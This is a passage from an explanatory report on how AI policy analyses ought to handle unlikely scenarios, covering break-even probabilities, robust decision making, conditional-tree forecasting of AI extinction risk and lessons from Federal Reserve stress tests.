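The correction fails if the analyst leaves a case out, because weighting can't restore a case that has no runs. If the report covered only fast and medium progress, the weighted total would be +2.5, and the government would adopt a policy it should reject. Cases the analyst studied only briefly also need careful checking, because their runs have large weights. An error of 20 in one of the ten slow runs shifts the final estimate by 1.4, but the same error in one of the 60 fast runs shifts it by less than 0.02. In a written report, the short passage on the likely case may therefore deserve the closest review.

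The analyst should reweight the result in a table like the one above, because readers can't be expected to do it in their heads. Writing the probabilities down before the detailed work starts also helps. Tetlock's experts gave higher probabilities after working through scenarios about Canada, and an analyst who sets the 5% after months on the fast case may likewise set it higher than they would have at the start.

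### When people disagree about the probability

Importance sampling needs a true probability, and in AI strategy people rarely agree on one. The analyst can instead report the break-even probability, at which the policy is neither good nor bad. Let f be the probability of fast progress, and keep the other two cases in their original proportion of 25 to 70. The average loss in those two cases is about 6.3, so the policy breaks even when

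100 × f = 6.3 × (1 − f)

which gives an f of about 6%. A reader who thinks fast progress has a 2% chance should reject the policy, and one who puts it at 10% should support it. Neither has to accept the analyst's 5%.

The fixed proportion is also an assumption, but the analyst can test it. The break-even probability would be 4.8% if slow progress were the only alternative to fast progress, and 9.1% if medium progress were. Anyone whose estimate for fast progress is outside that range can ignore the argument about the relative likelihood of medium and slow progress. The same method works for the other inputs. For example, at a 5% probability of fast progress, the policy would break even if its gain under fast progress were 120 instead of 100. Testing the gain matters because the analyst is probably no surer of the 100 than of the 5%.

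Here the analyst's estimate is one percentage point from the break-even value. An honest report would describe the decision as close and not present −1 as a firm reason to reject the policy. If the break-even probability had been 0.1% or 60%, most readers could have agreed on whether to adopt the policy even if they disagreed about AI.

### Robust decision making

A break-even probability is much harder to interpret when a dozen inputs are in dispute than when only one is. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems with many disputed inputs. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. The method builds on the exploratory modelling that Bankes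 proposed in 1992.

The analysts first agree with the people who commissioned the work on the available policies, the uncertain inputs, the outcomes that matter and a model that connects them. They then run the model under many combinations of the inputs, usually thousands to millions according to Lempert. They identify what the policy's failures have in common, use that to improve the policy, and test it again. According to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, the aim is a strategy that gives satisfactory results, though not necessarily the best ones, in as many scenarios as possible.

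Slides by Lempert (2016) describe a study of the Colorado River basin in which the US Bureau of Reclamation worked with seven states to compare water supply and demand over the next 50 years. The analysis used existing models of the river and covered 24,000 futures. In another case, analysts tested a transport plan for the Sacramento region to find where it was vulnerable. The plan had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

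The search for what failures have in common is called scenario discovery, and Bryant and Lempert describe a way to do it by computer in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). Their algorithm looks for a "box", a small set of conditions that picks out most of the failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The algorithm finds that 180 runs combine slow AI progress with high costs, and that the policy fails in 150 of them. The box then has a density of 83% (the share of its runs that are failures) and a coverage of 75% (the share of all failures that it contains). A larger box would usually contain more of the failures but also more successes, so analysts have to balance coverage against density. They also prefer boxes with few conditions, because people can remember them.

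A Cold War planner chose a worst case and then tested the forces against it. In scenario discovery, the analyst tests the policy first and then describes the case where it fails. That failure is the stated reason for studying the case, so nobody has to think the case likely.

The method can start without a best estimate of the future or agreed probabilities. People who disagree about the most likely outcome only have to agree on the range to search. Probabilities are needed at the end, when someone has to decide whether the box is likely enough to justify changing the policy. A break-even probability can help with that decision.

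Improving the policy is often more useful than deciding whether to accept it. Suppose the government prepared the AI policy but started it only when signs of fast progress appeared. Starting late might reduce the gain under fast progress from 100 to 70, and the preparations might cause a loss of 1 in the other two cases. The expected value would rise from −1 to about +2.6, and the break-even probability would fall from 6% to 1.4%. Most people who disagreed about the original policy could support this one if the signs came early enough to act on.

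Even a robust decision making study with 24,000 futures leaves out whatever its model leaves out, so a search based on the first-strike calculation would never have found the submarines. The method's developers complained in Scientific American that traditional analysis focuses on the well-understood parts of a problem and avoids the rest, but some of that criticism also applies to a method that needs a computer model. As with the Taiwan games, the share of runs in which a policy fails is not the probability that it will fail.

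The word "robust" also has more than one meaning. The original AI policy loses in two of the three cases, so a planner who wants satisfactory results in as many cases as possible would reject it. Another planner might want to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available choice. The government's largest possible regret is 10 if it adopts the policy, which happens if progress is medium, and 100 if it rejects the policy, which happens if progress is fast. This planner would therefore adopt it. The two planners reach opposite answers even though neither uses probabilities, so a report that calls a policy robust should also give the definition it used.

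The overview *Scenario discovery* lists applications to climate adaptation, emissions and water management, where analysts have well-developed models. The method is harder to apply to AI policy. The AI Futures Model already runs thousands of times with different inputs, so an analyst could mark the runs in which AI research becomes fully automated before the deal with China in *AI 2040: Plan A* takes effect, then search for the inputs that distinguish those runs from the rest. That would show which disagreements about AI matter for the timing of the deal, but not whether a deal made in time would work, because the model forecasts when AI will reach certain levels and doesn't cover inspections or diplomacy.

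### Finding the questions that would change a forecast

A report can also name the events that should make readers change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding such events. For a case study on AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024, *Conditional Trees*) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely, in some cases only if an earlier event had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

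They measured how informative a question was by how much its answer would be expected to change a forecaster's belief. Let p be the forecaster's current probability of extinction, a the probability if the event happens and b the probability if it doesn't. Then

value of information = P(event) × D(a, p) + P(no event) × D(b, p)

where D measures the distance between the new probability and the old one:

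D(a, p) = a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

Dividing the result by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen gives a percentage of the maximum. That percentage can be read as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question would remove on average.

One superforecaster in the study put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but would raise it to 10% if an event with a 0.5% chance happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The question of whether the event would happen scored 25% of the maximum. A question about an event with a 50% chance that would raise the estimate only to 0.12% would score about 0.25%. A question about an unlikely event can therefore be a hundred times as informative as one about a likelier event, but only if the unlikely event would change the forecast drastically. If the first event had a one-in-a-million chance, the question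 would score almost nothing.

Eight superforecasters, who thought extinction from AI very unlikely, rated some of the questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The highest score, 6.3%, went to a question about 2050: whether AI systems would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and whether experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

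These results are fragile. The 25% score came from one superforecaster, on a question about AI systems keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. The other seven gave that question about 0.5% on average, which brought the overall average to 3.6%. The differences between individual questions were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had also removed most of the 75 questions, including the one that later scored highest, after the superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The comparison with the websites was somewhat unequal, since people there mostly choose questions that interest them and are not looking for signs of something else.

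The study also shows why a report should explain what a condition means to the person judging it. One condition was that the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. Experts who were worried about AI took this as bad news and raised their estimates of extinction risk by about half on average. The superforecasters lowered theirs by about a fifth, probably because they assumed that such a world would have no artificial general intelligence at all. Reporting only that the risk changes if there is no aligned AI by 2070 would have left out this important disagreement.

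Seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of four events. They thought extinction was about 11 times as likely if all four happened, and about a third as likely if none did. By then two of them had raised their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news from the intervening months could explain these increases, but so could thinking through scenarios. Tetlock's work is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

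The measure is about beliefs, but a decision-maker may care more about whether a sign would change the decision. The break-even probability of fast progress for the three-case policy is 6%, so a sign that would raise the probability from 5% to 5.5% makes no difference, since the government should reject the policy either way. A sign that would raise the probability to 30% is worth waiting for. A report should therefore give priority to signs that could move the probability across the break-even point. Nobody knows yet whether forecasters would change their minds as much as they predicted, and the study's first questions won't all be settled until 2030.

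### What bank stress tests do well

Bank stress tests are based on an unlikely scenario, and the Federal Reserve uses the results to help set how much capital each large bank must hold. This gives banks a strong reason to dispute the scenario and the regulator a strong reason to explain it.

The severity comes largely from a published rule. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the designers model the scenario on American recessions since the Second World War. They choose a path for unemployment first, then make the other measures of economic activity consistent with it. The Federal Reserve's policy, adopted in 2013, calls for unemployment to rise by three to five percentage points, and in most cases to at least 10%. Unemployment was 4.5% at the end of 2025, so a five-point rise would have brought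 it only to 9.5%. The 2026 scenario has it rising by 5.5 points, to 10%.

A fixed minimum makes the test harder when the economy is doing well, which is when people are most likely to dismiss a recession as far-fetched. It also limits the designers' freedom to adjust the scenario's severity slightly to get the answer they want. Pentagon planners had no such limit when they assumed the worst conditions that seemed reasonable.

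The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) states that its scenarios are not forecasts, and supports this by printing a baseline next to the severe case. In the baseline, which is close to the average of private forecasters' projections, unemployment never goes above 4.6% and share prices rise by 4–5% a year. In the severe case, share prices fall by about 58% within three quarters. A reader who sees both is unlikely to mistake the severe case for what economists expect.

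The document gives no probability for the severe case. Unemployment has reached 10% in three American downturns since 1948, in the early 1980s, after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2020. That roughly indicates how often one part of the scenario occurs, but not how often it would coincide with the same falls in property and share prices. To compare the cost of extra capital with the expected losses it would prevent, a bank's board would need a probability estimate from another source.

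In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full, add guides for more of the scenario's variables and ask for public comment on the scenarios every year. It also published the draft 2026 scenarios for comment at that time. It received only five comments on them, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. In February 2026 it left banks' existing capital requirements in place until 2027, so that it could correct the models in response to comments before using them to set new requirements.

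Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. From 2028, the capital requirement will depend on the average of a bank's last two tests. Bao (2026), in the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since averaging each result with the previous year's halves the typical yearly change if results in different years vary independently. But when a bank does badly because it has become riskier, its capital requirement will also reflect only half of the effect in the first year.

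Michael Barr, who cast the vote against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Publishing a scenario early may also let banks prepare for that scenario in particular. The 2026 test used the banks' accounts as they stood on 31 December 2025, about two months after the draft scenario came out. In those two months, a bank could in principle have sold the assets that the scenario hit hardest and bought others that were just as risky but did better in it, and so passed the test without becoming safer.

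Publishing the rule for severity creates less of this problem than publishing every detail. The Federal Reserve could publish how severe the recession will be and hold back some of the details until after the date of the accounts. Under the new rules, banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes larger losses will count, so preparing for just one will help them less. Most AI scenarios don't have this problem because nobody is tested on them, so modelers would lose very little by publishing in advance how they will choose the severity.

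### The objection about false precision

People who dislike stated probabilities argue that a number such as 5% looks like a measurement when it is only somebody's opinion. Climate scientists gave a similar reason for refusing to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios. They are right to worry, because people can easily quote a number without the doubts that came with it. In the conditional trees study, the worried experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 17% on average, while superforecasters who answered the same questions put it at 0.25%. Averaging the two would give about 9%, which represents neither group's view and could make readers think the groups agree.

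But someone still has to judge the probability when the number is left out, as Schneider argued about emissions. A government that adopts the three-case policy is acting as if fast progress had more than about a 6% chance, even if nobody writes that down. Using words instead of a number can also hide disagreement about the odds. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues, who had all approved that sentence, what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

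Some evidence also suggests that precise numbers carry information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, 2018) found that forecasts from the tournament Mellers and colleagues studied became less accurate when rounded to a few broad categories, like those intelligence agencies express in words. But those questions were settled within months, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has a comparable record on AI takeover, so the result is a weak argument for writing 5% rather than "somewhere between 2% and 10%".

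A range is usually the best answer to the objection. The policy is worth about −4 if the chance of fast progress is 2%, and about +4 if it is 10%. This range is less satisfying than a single figure of −1, but it accurately shows that the evidence doesn't settle whether to adopt the policy, and that better evidence about the speed of AI progress would be worth paying for by the government. When experts fall into separate camps, the report should give a figure for each camp.

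### What the report should state

Four statements near the start of a report, and again in any summary that people might read on its own, would prevent most of the misunderstandings described here. For the three-case policy they might read:

- **Why the authors chose the assumption.** "We concentrate on fast progress because the policy matters most there. We do not think it is the likeliest case."
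- **How probable it is.** "We put fast progress at 5%, with a plausible range of 2% to 10%. We wrote these figures down before we studied the case in detail."
- **Which conclusions fail without it.** "If fast progress has less than about a 6% chance, the government should not adopt the policy. Our account of how the policy would work under fast progress does not depend on how likely that is."
- **When the authors will review it.** "We will revise these figures in January 2028, or earlier if AI companies report that their research has become fully automated."
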